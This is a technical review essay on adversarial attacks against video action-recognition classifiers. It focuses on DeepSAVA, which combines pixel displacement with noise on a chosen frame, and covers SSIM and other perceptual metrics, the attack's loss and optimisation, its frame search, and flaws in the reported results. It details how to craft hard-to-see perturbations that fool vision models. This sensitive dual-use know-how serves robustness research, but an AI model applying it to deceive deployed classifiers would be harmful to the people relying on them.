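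- The contrast factor compares the standard deviations, σ, which measure how widely the values in a patch spread around their mean.
- The structure factor uses the covariance, σ with the subscript xy. The covariance is high if the pixels that are brighter than average in one patch are also brighter than average in the other.

The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ are small and prevent division by zero. If C₃ is half of C₂, the last two factors combine, which gives the usual short form:

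$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

A program moves the patch across the frame one pixel at a time and averages the results.

The example is a patch of 4 by 4 pixels containing a vertical edge, with the values 20, 20, 230, 230 in each row. In the noisy version, 8 is added to half the pixels and subtracted from the others in a chequerboard pattern. In the shifted version, the content is one pixel further to the right, so each row becomes 20, 20, 20, 230. The table leaves out the constants, which have little effect here.

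| | Original | With noise | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 125 | 125 | 72.5 |
| Standard deviation | 105 | 105.3 | 90.9 |
| Covariance with original | 11,025 | 11,025 | 5,512.5 |
| Brightness factor | 1 | 1.000 | 0.868 |
| Contrast factor | 1 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Structure factor | 1 | 0.997 | 0.577 |
| SSIM | 1 | 0.997 | 0.496 |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 64 | 11,025 |

The one-pixel shift halves the SSIM score, while the noise barely changes it. Most of the drop comes from the structure factor, because one column of pixels is now dark where the original was bright.

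The short form of SSIM shows why it reacts to misalignment. If two patches have the same mean, their mean squared error equals σx² + σy² − 2σxy. Without the constants, it follows that

$$1-\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

SSIM therefore still depends on differences between pixels at the same position, but it divides them by the local contrast. *Understanding SSIM*, a 2020 analysis, attributes the small discrepancies between the two measures partly to SSIM's local patches and partly to its constants.

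SSIM is a better guide than a norm to how visible noise is, because it divides by local contrast. The same noise of 8 would lower SSIM to about 0.48 in a patch of uniform grey, with C₂ at its usual value of 58.5, but it had almost no effect at the strong edge. Wang and Bovik also observed that noise looked severe on a smooth face but was hard to see in textured areas.

### SSIM after a rotation

The third premise is false for the Einstein photograph, whose SSIM was lower after the rotation (0.549) than after the noise (0.576). SSIM was lower still after the zoom and the shift. Mu and colleagues cite this article for their claim that SSIM matches human perception better than norms do.

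SSIM exaggerates the effect of a rotation less than the mean squared error does. The rotation's mean squared error was 1.9 times that of the noise, but its SSIM loss (1 − SSIM) was only 1.06 times that of the noise. Rotation changes pixels most at strong edges, where contrast is high, and SSIM divides the changes by the contrast.

Mu and colleagues illustrate the premise with four altered versions of one frame:

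| Change to the frame | Norm | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 3.72 | 0.92 |
| Scaling and noise | 4.12 | 0.92 |
| Rotation and noise | 4.01 | 0.91 |
| Rotation, scaling and noise | 3.91 | 0.92 |

Every version contains noise, so the figures don't show the effect of rotation or scaling alone. Adding a rotation raised the norm by only 8% and slightly lowered SSIM, so the comparison doesn't show a clear advantage for SSIM.

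Image-quality researchers have long known about this problem. *A Simple CW-SSIM Kernel-based Nearest Neighbor Method for Handwritten Digit Classification* (2010) calls high sensitivity to translation, scaling and rotation the major drawback of ordinary SSIM. *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-To-Image Translation* (2024), a review of measures for medical scans, notes that researchers have developed specialised alternatives to deal with slight misalignment.

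For a single still frame, this weakness makes an SSIM budget stricter about moved pixels than a viewer would be. If an attack moves pixels and still keeps SSIM at 0.98, the high score can't be explained by SSIM being insensitive to movement.

### Measures that tolerate small shifts

Wang and Simoncelli (2005), in *Translation Insensitive Image Similarity in Complex Wavelet Domain*, designed CW-SSIM to ignore small shifts. It first breaks the picture into small wave patterns of different sizes and directions. A complex number c describes each pattern, with a magnitude for its strength and a phase for the position of its peaks. A small shift changes the phases of neighbouring patterns by about the same amount. Sampat, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Complex Wavelet Structural Similarity*, argue that such a consistent change leaves the structure of the image intact. The score for one location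 is

$$\frac{2\left|\sum_i c_{x,i}\,c_{y,i}^{*}\right|+K}{\sum_i |c_{x,i}|^2+\sum_i |c_{y,i}|^2+K}$$

where K is a small constant and the asterisk reverses the sign of the phase, so that each product contains the phase difference between the two pictures. Suppose there are two patterns of strength 1 and K is negligible. If both phases change by 40 degrees, the two products point the same way and the score is 1. If one phase changes by +40 degrees and the other by −40, the products partly cancel and the score falls to 0.77.

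Small rotations and zooms also get high CW-SSIM scores because, within a small area, they are nearly the same as a shift. On the Einstein photograph, the score was 0.92 after rotation and 0.81 after noise, which matches Wang and Bovik's view of the images' quality. An optimised displacement field may score lower, since it can move nearby pixels in different directions.

Other measures use neural networks. LPIPS passes both pictures through an image classification network and compares the resulting features. DISTS also compares features, but gives more weight to similar texture than to exact alignment. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (Bhardwaj, Ballé and colleagues, 2020) introduces PIM, which learns from pairs of video frames 1/30 of a second apart. Its training favours features that persist across both frames, so it learns to ignore tiny movements.

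Ghildyal and Liu tested all these measures on a large collection of picture triplets, each with an original and two distorted versions. They used each measure to rank the two versions by closeness to the original, then shifted both versions sideways and counted how often the ranking reversed. In their example of a one-pixel shift, no viewer changed their judgment of which version was closer.

| Measure | Agreement with viewers | Reversals, 1-pixel shift | Reversals, 3-pixel shift |
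|---|---|---|---|
| l2 norm | 62.9% | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| SSIM | 61.4% | 3.2% | 13.7% |
| CW-SSIM | 61.5% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| LPIPS | 68.6% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| DISTS | 68.8% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| PIM-1 | 67.5% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

On this test, SSIM was no better than the l2 norm at matching viewers, and its choice reversed more often after a 3-pixel shift. CW-SSIM had only a small advantage over SSIM at 3 pixels and none at 1 pixel, so its good scores on the Einstein photograph may not be typical. The learned measures matched viewers more often, and their choices reversed less often. Their agreement with viewers, about 68%, is close to the practical limit, because Bhardwaj and colleagues report that human raters agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time.

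LPIPS has its own weakness here because it relies on the same kind of network that the attacker wants to fool. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) describes earlier work in which adversarial images looked similar to the originals but had a large LPIPS distance from them.

VMAF, a video quality score from Netflix, combines several measures to predict viewers' ratings. Like SSIM, it compares each frame with the original at the same positions, so a small shift probably lowers it, though Ghildyal and Liu did not include it in their test. Plinskiy and colleagues report VMAF, SSIM and LPIPS for attacked videos, averaged over all the attacks they ran on each classifier. The measures sometimes disagree, so an attack can seem more or less noticeable depending on which one is reported. Attacked videos had a slightly higher SSIM for TimeSformer than for C2D, an older convolutional model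 (0.941 against 0.935), but a much lower VMAF (90.9 against 97.4, out of 100). LPIPS was almost the same for both.

### One altered frame among forty

SSIM gives one score per frame, so an attacker who wants a single limit for the whole video must combine the scores. DeepSAVA usually alters one frame in a video of 40. The main text of the paper says that the similarity loss is the sum of the SSIM losses of all frames, while an appendix gives a formula that averages SSIM over the whole video. The difference is large:

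| Reported for the video | SSIM of the altered frame if losses add up | SSIM of the altered frame if scores are averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 0.98 | At least 0.98 | At least 0.20 |
| Mean loss of 0.0233 (attack on I3D) | About 0.98 | About 0.07 |

Under the averaging formula, the altered frame could look nothing like the original and the video would still score 0.98.

The published numbers are consistent with summing the SSIM loss over frames rather than averaging it. SSIM can't fall below −1, so one frame can lose at most 2, which becomes 0.05 when averaged over 40 frames. Mu and colleagues set SSIM limits of 0.94 and 0.92, which allow losses of 0.06 and 0.08. If they had averaged, no change to a single frame could have reached these limits. The instructions for their published code (*DeepSAVA*, by Mu, Ruan and colleagues) also give 0.08 as an example of a maximum SSIM loss. Some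 reported losses exceed 0.05, including an average of 0.053 for successful attacks on Inception-v3.

The norms provide a separate check. Mu and colleagues explain their norm budget of 0.1 as a total of 4 over 40 frames, so they do average the norm over the video. The I3D attack with a mean SSIM loss of 0.0233 had an average norm of 0.055, or 2.2 in the single altered frame. In their illustration, a frame with a norm of 3.72 still had an SSIM of 0.92, so a frame with a norm of 2.2 is very unlikely to have an SSIM of 0.07.

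The altered frames in the I3D attack therefore had an average SSIM of about 0.98. An average over the altered frames alone would fit these one-frame results as well as the sum does, because the two differ only when the attack alters several frames. At least one reported figure is also wrong, because one table row lists an average SSIM loss (0.099) higher than the maximum (0.094).

For a sparse attack, the worst frame's score is more informative than the average over the video, because untouched frames improve the average. But the worst frame's score does not measure flicker. Shifting all 40 frames of a video by one pixel produces about 40 times the summed loss of shifting only one, but a viewer has nothing to notice because the picture stays steady, whereas a single shifted frame makes it jump and return. *Understanding SSIM* mentions a video version, 3D-SSIM, which takes some account of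 time by comparing blocks that span several frames.

### Whether one frame passes unseen

*Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004) introduced SSIM as an alternative to measuring how visible errors are. SSIM rates how well a picture's structure survives, and a change can be obvious without harming that structure. For example, uniformly changing the brightness of the Einstein photograph shifted each pixel by about 18 steps out of 255, yet SSIM was 0.987, which meets a budget requiring at least 0.98. In a single frame of a video, such a change would probably look like a flash.

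The thresholds in the DeepSAVA paper don't come from tests with video either. Mu and colleagues based their SSIM limits on a study of attacks on photographs, which used a budget of 0.95. They support the claim that a norm of 4 is imperceptible by citing a paper on increasing image resolution.

They also argue that viewers are less likely to notice a distortion in one frame than in a still picture, because the frame appears for only 0.047 seconds. The duration is roughly right, since a frame lasts 0.04 seconds at UCF101's 25 frames per second. But they cite a paper on generating adversarial images, not a study of human vision. People easily see a camera flash that lasts about a thousandth of a second, so a short duration alone doesn't make something invisible.

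Viewers have little time to see fine detail such as faint noise in a single altered frame, because the next frame replaces it almost immediately. However, the altered frame appears in exactly the same place as its neighbours, so any displacement looks like a sudden movement. People in Ghildyal and Liu's study compared two pictures side by side, so they could not use this cue. Their detection rates could therefore be too low for a shift in one frame of a video, because viewers would see movement, or too high, because the frame is so brief.

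Mu and colleagues describe their altered frames as "a little bit shaky but not obvious in human eyes". They base this on example frames and demonstration videos, and did not test it on viewers. Wei and colleagues also rely on example frames for their sparse noise attack, and Plinskiy and colleagues report only computed scores. Viewers plausibly miss DeepSAVA's altered frame, given its SSIM of about 0.98, but this has not been tested.

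A direct test is to play clean and attacked clips at normal speed and ask viewers which ones contain a disturbance. The clean clips are essential because some people report differences that aren't there, as they did for 6.7% of the identical pairs in Ghildyal and Liu's study. Unaltered UCF101 clips may cause even more false reports, since many already contain camera movement.

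## How displacement and noise are combined on chosen frames

Moving pixels and adding noise exploit different weaknesses of a classifier, and training a network to resist one does little to protect it from the other. Researchers first combined the two in attacks on photographs. DeepSAVA applied the combination to video and added a search for which frame to alter.

### Independent weaknesses

Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness to noise and robustness to moved pixels as largely "orthogonal", meaning that a network can have one without the other. Training on adversarial noise can make a network worse at handling moved pixels. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a grid search over rotations and translations reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 26.0% and a noise-trained network's to 1.2%.

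They found that the accuracy losses from displacement and noise roughly add up, though they can only do so until accuracy reaches zero. They tested several noise budgets. For each one, they rotated and shifted the image, either at random or by grid search, and then optimised noise on top of that. They published the results as curves, without exact figures.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses a simplified problem to explain why the two kinds of robustness conflict. The label is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong value, usually close to the label, and many weak values, which lean only slightly towards it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak values, with an average of 0.02 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has an average of 200 in that direction and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label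 about 98% of the time. Noise that shifts each value by 0.04 against the label changes the sum's average to −200, so its sign is wrong about 98% of the time.

A classifier can resist this noise by relying on the strong value, which a change of 0.04 hardly affects. But a small translation moves the strong value to another position, so the classifier reads a weak value in its place. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this problem does well against both attacks. If the translation can move the strong value to many positions, the average error rate under the two attacks is close to 50% at best, about the same as guessing.

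Real networks also show the conflict, though less severely. On CIFAR10, Tramèr and Boneh used noise of up to 4/255, rotations of up to 30 degrees and translations of up to 3 pixels.

| Network trained on | Accuracy under noise | Accuracy if the attacker picks the worse change for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise | 71.0% | 8.7% |
| Rotations and translations | 0.0% | 0.0% |

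A network trained on whichever change was worse for each image kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could pick either.

### Sharing one budget

An attacker with a full noise budget and a full rotation budget can leave either one unused, so the combined attack is at least as strong as either part. Tramèr and Boneh therefore tested a stricter version in which the two changes share a budget. If the attacker uses half of the rotation budget, only half of the noise budget remains. On CIFAR10, the limits are 15 degrees of rotation, 1.5 pixels of translation and 2/255 of noise. The attack draws random rotations and translations within the limits, optimises noise on each result and keeps the one that is worst for the classifier.

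They ran it against networks trained to resist both changes:

| Dataset | Changes | Accuracy if the attacker picks one | Accuracy if the attacker mixes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Noise and rotation-translation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR10 | Noise and rotation-translation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR10 | Two kinds of noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Combining noise with pixel displacement reduced accuracy by a further 21 percentage points on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR10. Combining two kinds of noise, one that limits the largest change and one that limits the sum of all changes, reduced it by only 3 points.

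The difference makes sense for a classifier that adds up its weighted inputs. Half of one noise pattern plus half of another shifts the total by the average of the two full shifts, so the mixture can't do more harm than the stronger pattern alone. A rotation's effect doesn't shrink in proportion to its budget. With half the range of angles, an attacker may still find one that is almost as harmful, and the half-strength noise adds to its effect. For their simplified problem, Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing noise with moved pixels is stronger than choosing between them, as long as the classifier gives the strong value the most weight.

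Adding displacement to noise helps only if noise alone fails on some inputs. Noise alone reduced the ordinary CIFAR10 network's accuracy to 0%, so displacement could add nothing. A sparse attack, which alters only some frames of a video, leaves more room for improvement. When Mu and colleagues used the noise attack of Wei and colleagues to alter one frame of each UCF101 video, it fooled a CNN+LSTM on only 52.8% of them.

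### Edges and flat areas

*Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason to combine displacement with noise. Noise can alter the flat backgrounds that displacement leaves unchanged, while displacement can alter edges far more than a noise budget allows.

For example, a frame might contain an edge between brightness 20 and brightness 230, next to a grey wall of brightness 120. The attacker may add noise of up to 8 and move pixels by up to half a pixel.

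| Attack | Highest value on the dark side of the edge | Highest value on the wall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 120 |
| Noise | 28 | 128 |
| Displacement | 125 | 120 |
| Both | 133 | 128 |

Only the combined attack can produce a picture with a value of 125 at the edge and 128 on the wall. Jordan and colleagues prove a general version of this for pictures with both high-contrast and low-contrast areas, as almost all photographs have.

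Their white-box attack applies several changes one after another, each with its own limit. On CIFAR-10 the limits were 8 brightness steps for noise, 7.5 degrees for rotation, 3.2 pixels for translation and 1.6 pixels for a displacement field. All the changes are differentiable, so gradients can guide them together.

Jordan and colleagues treat rotation separately from the displacement field because the two have different limits, even though every rotation is a displacement field. Their attack allows a rotation of 7.5 degrees, which moves the corner of a 32-pixel image about 2.2 pixels sideways. A displacement field with a limit of 1.6 pixels could not reproduce that rotation.

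They report that the combined attacks caused far more errors than the individual ones at the same level of distortion. They measured distortion with scores such as LPIPS and SSIM, so viewers may not find the pictures equally similar to the originals. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports a similar pattern for an attack that changes an image's colours. Adding other changes to that attack barely increased the LPIPS distance and sometimes reduced it. A combination can reduce distortion because each change can be smaller.

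*Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* extends the idea to universal attacks, where the attacker prepares one change in advance and applies it to every image. Its method, GUAP, can produce noise, a displacement field or both. On several networks, it improved the success rate over earlier universal attacks by more than 15% on CIFAR-10 and more than 19% on ImageNet. Wenjie Ruan, who helped design GUAP, later worked on DeepSAVA.

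### How DeepSAVA alters a video

Mu and colleagues present DeepSAVA, a white-box, untargeted attack, as the first video attack to combine noise with a spatial transformation. None of the seven earlier video attacks in their comparison moves pixels.

The attack has three parts:

- The mask M is a list with one entry per frame, 1 for a frame to alter and 0 for a frame to leave alone. If the attack alters only the third frame of a five-frame video, M is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0).
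- The displacement field U holds a horizontal and a vertical shift for every pixel.
- The noise N holds a number to add to every colour value.

If X is the original video and S is the spatial transformer, which moves pixels by bilinear interpolation, the altered video is

$$\hat{X} = S(U, X, M) + N \cdot M$$

The program first moves the pixels in the selected frames, then adds noise. Suppose a pixel has brightness 20 and the pixel to its right has brightness 230. If the displacement U moves the sampling position 0.1 pixels to the right, bilinear interpolation gives 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 230 = 41. If the noise N is +3 at that pixel, the final value is 44. In all other frames, the program leaves the pixels in place and multiplies the noise by zero.

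DeepSAVA adds the noise after the displacement, so interpolation does not alter it. If it added the noise first, interpolation would average neighbouring noise values and weaken the finest patterns.

Together, the shifts and noise values of one 224 by 224 colour frame give the attacker 250,880 numbers to choose.

### The loss

DeepSAVA looks for the mask, displacement field and noise that minimise

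$$L = \lambda\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(\hat{X},X)\bigr) - \ell_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

The similarity part, 1 − SSIM summed over all frames, grows as the altered video looks less like the original. The classification part, ℓ_adv, is the cross-entropy. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, the cross-entropy is −log p, and the loss becomes

$$L = \lambda\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(\hat{X},X)\bigr) + \log p$$

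The attack can therefore lower the loss by reducing p, the probability the network assigns to the correct label, or by keeping the altered frame closer to the original. The constant λ sets the weight of the second aim relative to the first. If an attack lowers p from 0.9 to 0.1, log p falls by 2.2. An SSIM loss of 0.05 adds only 0.05 when λ is 1, or 0.075 when λ is 1.5. The classification part is much larger than the similarity part, so moderate changes in λ should have little effect on the success rate.

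Mu and colleagues checked this on 200 UCF101 videos, always altering the first frame. The table gives the success rate for each λ, with the average SSIM loss of the successful attacks in brackets.

| Classifier | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1.0 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 56.9% (0.043) | 56.9% (0.041) | 56.9% (0.040) |
| I3D | 51.2% (0.032) | 48.8% (0.027) | 48.2% (0.020) |
| Inception-v3 | 66.1% (0.053) | 65.1% (0.052) | 64.2% (0.045) |

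Nearly doubling λ lowered the success rate by at most 3 percentage points. Mu and colleagues chose a λ of 1.5 for the CNN+LSTM and 1.0 for the other two networks. For I3D, a λ of 1.5 would have made the attack less visible, reducing the average SSIM loss by about a quarter, from 0.027 to 0.020. The success rate would have fallen by only 0.6 points, or about one video in a sample of 200.

DeepSAVA's loss has no lower bound, because log p keeps falling as p approaches zero. Wei and colleagues used −log(1 − p), which levels off. When p drops from 0.1 to 0.01, their term falls by only 0.1, while DeepSAVA's falls by 2.3. DeepSAVA can therefore keep lowering its loss by altering the frame further, long after the label has changed. It needs a separate limit, and Mu and colleagues' published code offers three: a maximum of 100 steps, a maximum SSIM loss or a norm budget.

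Unlike stAdv, DeepSAVA has no loss term that penalises differences between the shifts of neighbouring pixels. Only the SSIM term discourages uneven shifts, and it does so at edges and in textured areas, where they damage the frame's structure. Shifting pixels within a patch of uniform colour doesn't change the frame, so the shifts there can take any value without affecting SSIM or the label.

### The Adam updates

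Once the mask is fixed, the rest of the problem is differentiable. A standard method called Adam updates the shifts and noise values in small steps. For each number, it keeps a running average of the gradient, written ḡ, and a running average of the squared gradient, written q. Leaving out some small corrections, the update is

$$\text{new value} = \text{old value} - \alpha\,\frac{\bar{g}}{\sqrt{q}}$$

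Mu and colleagues set the learning rate α to 0.01. In the first step the fraction is either +1 or −1, so every number with a nonzero gradient moves by 0.01, much as in a gradient-sign attack. Later, a number continues to move by about 0.01 per step if its gradient keeps the same sign, but the steps become smaller if the sign keeps changing, because the positive and negative gradients cancel in the average.

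The same gradient guides both the displacement and the noise. Suppose that at the edge in the earlier example, the loss falls by 0.002 for each step of added brightness, so the gradient for the noise is −0.002. Moving the source position one pixel to the right adds 210 steps of brightness, so the gradient for the shift is −0.002 × 210 = −0.42. On a uniform wall, the gradient for the shift is zero, and Adam changes only the noise. The program therefore uses displacement at edges without a separate rule to locate them.

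Mu and colleagues argue that a limit of 100 steps also keeps the changes small, since each step can make only a small change. The size of that change depends on the unit of the shifts, which their formulas do not specify. If the unit is one pixel, ten steps in the same direction move a pixel by about 0.1 pixels. If the shifts use a scale from −1 to 1 across the frame, as spatial transformers often do, the same ten steps move it about 11 pixels in a 224-pixel frame. The high SSIM of the altered frames makes such large shifts unlikely near strong edges, but the number of steps alone does not show that the movement is small.

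### Searching for the frame

Adam can't be used to choose the frame because it relies on gradients, which describe the effect of tiny changes, and a mask entry can only be 0 or 1. DeepSAVA therefore searches over masks directly, whereas Wei and colleagues had added the l2,1 norm to the loss to reduce the number of frames their attack used.

A 40-frame video has 40 possible masks if the attack alters one frame, 780 if it alters two, 91,390 if it alters four and about 18.6 million if it alters seven. Each mask requires a separate run of Adam, so trying every mask is feasible only when the attack alters few frames.

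DeepSAVA uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best option when each trial takes a lot of computation. It builds a statistical model from the masks already tried and their losses. For each untried mask, the model predicts a loss and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function combines the two into a score, and the program tries the mask with the highest score next.

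The acquisition function in DeepSAVA is expected improvement. If M⁺ is the best mask so far and a lower loss is better, the expected improvement of a mask M is

$$\mathrm{EI}(M) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\bigl(L(M^+) - L(M),\; 0\bigr)\bigr]$$

This is the average amount by which the new mask would beat the best one, counting every failure as zero. A mask whose loss is uncertain can score highly even if its predicted loss is mediocre, because a bad result counts as zero and a good one might be much better than the current best. The formula in the paper has the two losses in the opposite order, which suits a quantity that the search maximises.

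Mu and colleagues call the procedure an alternating optimisation. It works as follows:

1. Bayesian optimisation proposes a mask.
2. Adam starts with fresh values for the shifts and noise and optimises them for that mask.
3. The program adds the mask and its final loss to the list of past trials.
4. It repeats these steps for a set number of trials.
5. It takes the mask with the lowest loss and runs Adam once more to make the final video.

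One search runs inside the other. A trial on one frame reuses only the losses from earlier trials, not their displacement or noise.

### An invented example with five frames

All the numbers in this example are invented. A classifier correctly labels a five-frame clip "playing guitar" with a probability of 0.90. The attacker may alter one frame and sets λ to 1. Before the attack, the loss is log 0.90 = −0.11.

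The search begins with frames 1 and 4. Adam optimises the displacement and noise for each, with these results:

| Frame | Probability of the correct label | SSIM loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.03 | −0.48 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.04 | −1.01 |

Altering frame 1 leaves the label unchanged, but altering frame 4 changes it because "playing violin" now has a probability of 0.45. The best loss so far is −1.01.

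The model now predicts the loss of the three untried frames. It assumes that neighbouring frames have similar losses, so it expects frame 3 to do nearly as well as frame 4. It is less certain about frame 5, which has a tried frame on only one side. If each prediction follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected improvement is

$$(L^+ - \mu)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{L^+ - \mu}{\sigma}$$

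where L⁺ is the best loss so far, φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a value below z.

| Frame | Predicted loss | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.65 | 0.30 | 0.017 |
| 3 | −0.85 | 0.30 | 0.056 |
| 5 | −0.80 | 0.40 | 0.076 |

The program tries frame 5 next, although frame 3 has the better predicted loss, because the prediction for frame 5 is less certain and so leaves more chance of a large improvement. Adam lowers the probability of "playing guitar" to 0.10 with an SSIM loss of 0.05, for a total loss of −2.25. If the attacker allowed only three trials, the search ends here, and Adam makes the final video by altering frame 5. Frames 2 and 3 remain untested, so one of them might have been better.

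### What the search costs

Mu and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with trying all 40 frames one by one, on 100 videos from UCF101. Bayesian optimisation took 16.1 seconds per video and the full search took 70.4. The full search spent about 1.8 seconds on each frame, so Bayesian optimisation took about as long as trying nine frames.

| Classifier | Success rate, both methods | Average loss, Bayesian optimisation | Average loss, all frames |
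|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 55.81% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Inception-v3 | 72.22% | 3.39 | 3.39 |
| I3D | 100% | 1.35 | 1.35 |

The success rates were identical, but Bayesian optimisation found a lower average loss on the CNN+LSTM. Mu and colleagues recorded the maximum loss over all frames and treated it as the upper limit of performance, so the attacker must want to raise this loss, unlike the L in their algorithm. The lower average therefore means that Bayesian optimisation sometimes missed the most harmful frame.

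Mu and colleagues also tried two other search methods, simulated annealing and a genetic algorithm, which both start from candidate solutions and improve them through random changes. They report that each took about 200 seconds, compared with about 16 for Bayesian optimisation. That is nearly three times as long as trying every frame, so neither method was worth using when only one frame was altered.

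When the attack alters one frame, Bayesian optimisation saves less than a minute per video over a full search of every frame, so an attacker preparing a single clip could test them all. The saving matters more when someone attacks thousands of videos to test a classifier, or when the attack alters several frames. At 1.8 seconds per trial, testing every set of four frames would take almost two days per video. The comparison with a full search covers only single frames, so it does not show how close Bayesian optimisation comes to the best set of four.

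### A free displacement field instead of a rotation

The opening figure of the DeepSAVA paper shows a frame after rotation and scaling with added noise, and Mu and colleagues justify the spatial changes by pointing to cameras that shake, vibrate or rotate. However, the attack optimises a free displacement field, not a rotation or a zoom. *Enhancing robustness in video recognition models* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2024), a journal version that adds a training method for defence, again says that the spatial changes mirror real-world scenarios.

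An attack with a true rotation and zoom would need four numbers per frame: an angle θ, a scale s, a horizontal shift c and a vertical shift f. These would determine the movement of every pixel:

$$u = (s\cos\theta - 1)\,x - (s\sin\theta)\,y + c$$
$$v = (s\sin\theta)\,x + (s\cos\theta - 1)\,y + f$$

Rotating a 224-pixel frame by 1 degree and scaling it by 1.02, with no translation, moves each corner by about 4.2 pixels and leaves the centre in place. The 2% zoom is just enough to prevent empty corners, because a 1-degree rotation requires about 1.7%.

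Replacing 100,352 shifts with four numbers would make the attack harder to direct at the features that matter to the classifier. A free displacement field can bend the outline of a guitar without moving the background, while a rotation moves both. Since SSIM is sensitive to displacement at every edge, a rotation would use up much of the similarity budget on parts of the frame that hardly affect the label. To stay within the same budget, the rotation would probably have to be very small, and the attack would have to rely more on noise.

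Adam would also be less suitable for the spatial part because the gradient for an angle is a sum over all pixels, and contributions from different parts of the frame can cancel. Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient search performed poorly for rotations and translations. But they searched up to 30 degrees in either direction, and gradients may work better within a degree or two, where the loss is less likely to rise and fall repeatedly.

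Grid search would be possible but slow. Adding five scales to the 775 combinations of Engstrom and colleagues gives 3,875 per frame, or 155,000 for a 40-frame video, before any noise. Bayesian optimisation would be a more practical way to choose the four numbers together with the frame, since it needs no gradients and suits problems with few unknowns. Adam would then optimise only the noise.

Every combination of rotation, zoom and translation is also a possible displacement field, so with the same noise, limits and frame, no rotation can achieve a lower loss than the best displacement field. An optimiser may miss that field, which means the attack's measured success rate is not a strict upper limit for rotation and zoom. It probably still overestimates what they could achieve.

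## What the combined attack achieved

On UCF101, DeepSAVA had its highest success rate against I3D, changing the label of 99.9% of the videos by altering one frame in 40. When it altered the first frame instead of searching for the best one, the rate was 47.6%. Mu and colleagues published these results in 2021, and newer classifiers have since superseded the three they attacked.

### The experiments

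Mu and colleagues randomly selected 200 test videos from different classes and gave them all the same length of 40 frames. They attacked three classifiers on two datasets, with the following accuracy before the attack:

| Classifier | UCF101 | HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|
| I3D | 94.9% | 80% |
| CNN+LSTM | 74% | 43% |
| Inception-v3 | 71.2% | 47% |

They label these figures "training accuracy", so accuracy on the test videos may be lower.

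In most of the experiments, the attack alters one frame and stops after at most 100 Adam iterations. Mu and colleagues ran the main experiments ten times and give averages with 99% confidence intervals. Any wrong label counts as a success, however close it is to the right one. The classifier mistakes applying eye makeup for applying lipstick in one of their examples, and parallel bars for a haircut in another.

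Mu and colleagues compared DeepSAVA with the sparse noise attack of Wei and colleagues and with a flickering attack. *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* (2021) introduced flickering, which changes the overall colour of every frame, and reports a 93% success rate for a pattern that works across videos. Mu and colleagues limited the attack to one frame, where it fooled I3D on only 1.2% of UCF101 videos and on none from HMDB51. A colour change in one frame is no longer a flicker, so this result is little evidence of how well the original attack works.

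The table shows the success rates when one frame is altered. In the first three result columns, that frame is always the first in the video.

| Dataset and classifier | Noise | Displacement | Both | Both, with the frame chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101, I3D | 10.1% | 30.0% | 47.6% | 99.9% |
| UCF101, Inception-v3 | 42.5% | 63.9% | 68.9% | 70.4% |
| UCF101, CNN+LSTM | 52.8% | 55.3% | 56.2% | 57.2% |
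| HMDB51, I3D | 5.7% | not reported | 46.4% | 99.9% |
| HMDB51, Inception-v3 | 45.8% | not reported | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| HMDB51, CNN+LSTM | 95.2% | not reported | 99.3% | 100% |

### Which videos the success rate counts

Mu and colleagues define the success rate as the percentage of adversarial videos that the classifier mislabels. They do not say whether this includes videos it mislabelled before the attack. For a classifier that is right only 43% of the time, including them could greatly change the result.

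The reported figures indicate that the success rates exclude videos the classifier mislabels without any attack. On HMDB51, I3D mislabels about 20% of videos without an attack, yet the one-frame flickering attack has a success rate of 0%, so existing mistakes can't count as successes. They can't count as failures either, because DeepSAVA's success rate against the CNN+LSTM is 100%, even though that model classifies only 43% of HMDB51 videos correctly without an attack.

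The decimals in the success rates also suggest that only correctly classified videos count. With 200 videos, every success rate from a single run would be a multiple of 0.5%. In the experiment on the constant λ, however, the rates for I3D include 48.78%, which is 80 videos out of 164. The rates for Inception-v3 fit a total of 109 videos, and the rate for the CNN+LSTM fits 72 or 144. If only correctly classified videos count, a less accurate classifier should have a lower total.

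Some experiments seem to have used even fewer videos. Mu and colleagues say that they selected 200 videos for the tests with fixed budgets, but most of the success rates for I3D fit a total of 79, and all those for the CNN+LSTM fit 70. They don't explain the difference. The running times also suggest fewer than 200 videos. The search for a frame takes about 16 seconds per video, so 200 videos would need about 3,200 seconds, but they report 1,484 seconds for a whole run against I3D. With 70 or 79 videos, a single video changes the success rate by more than a percentage point.

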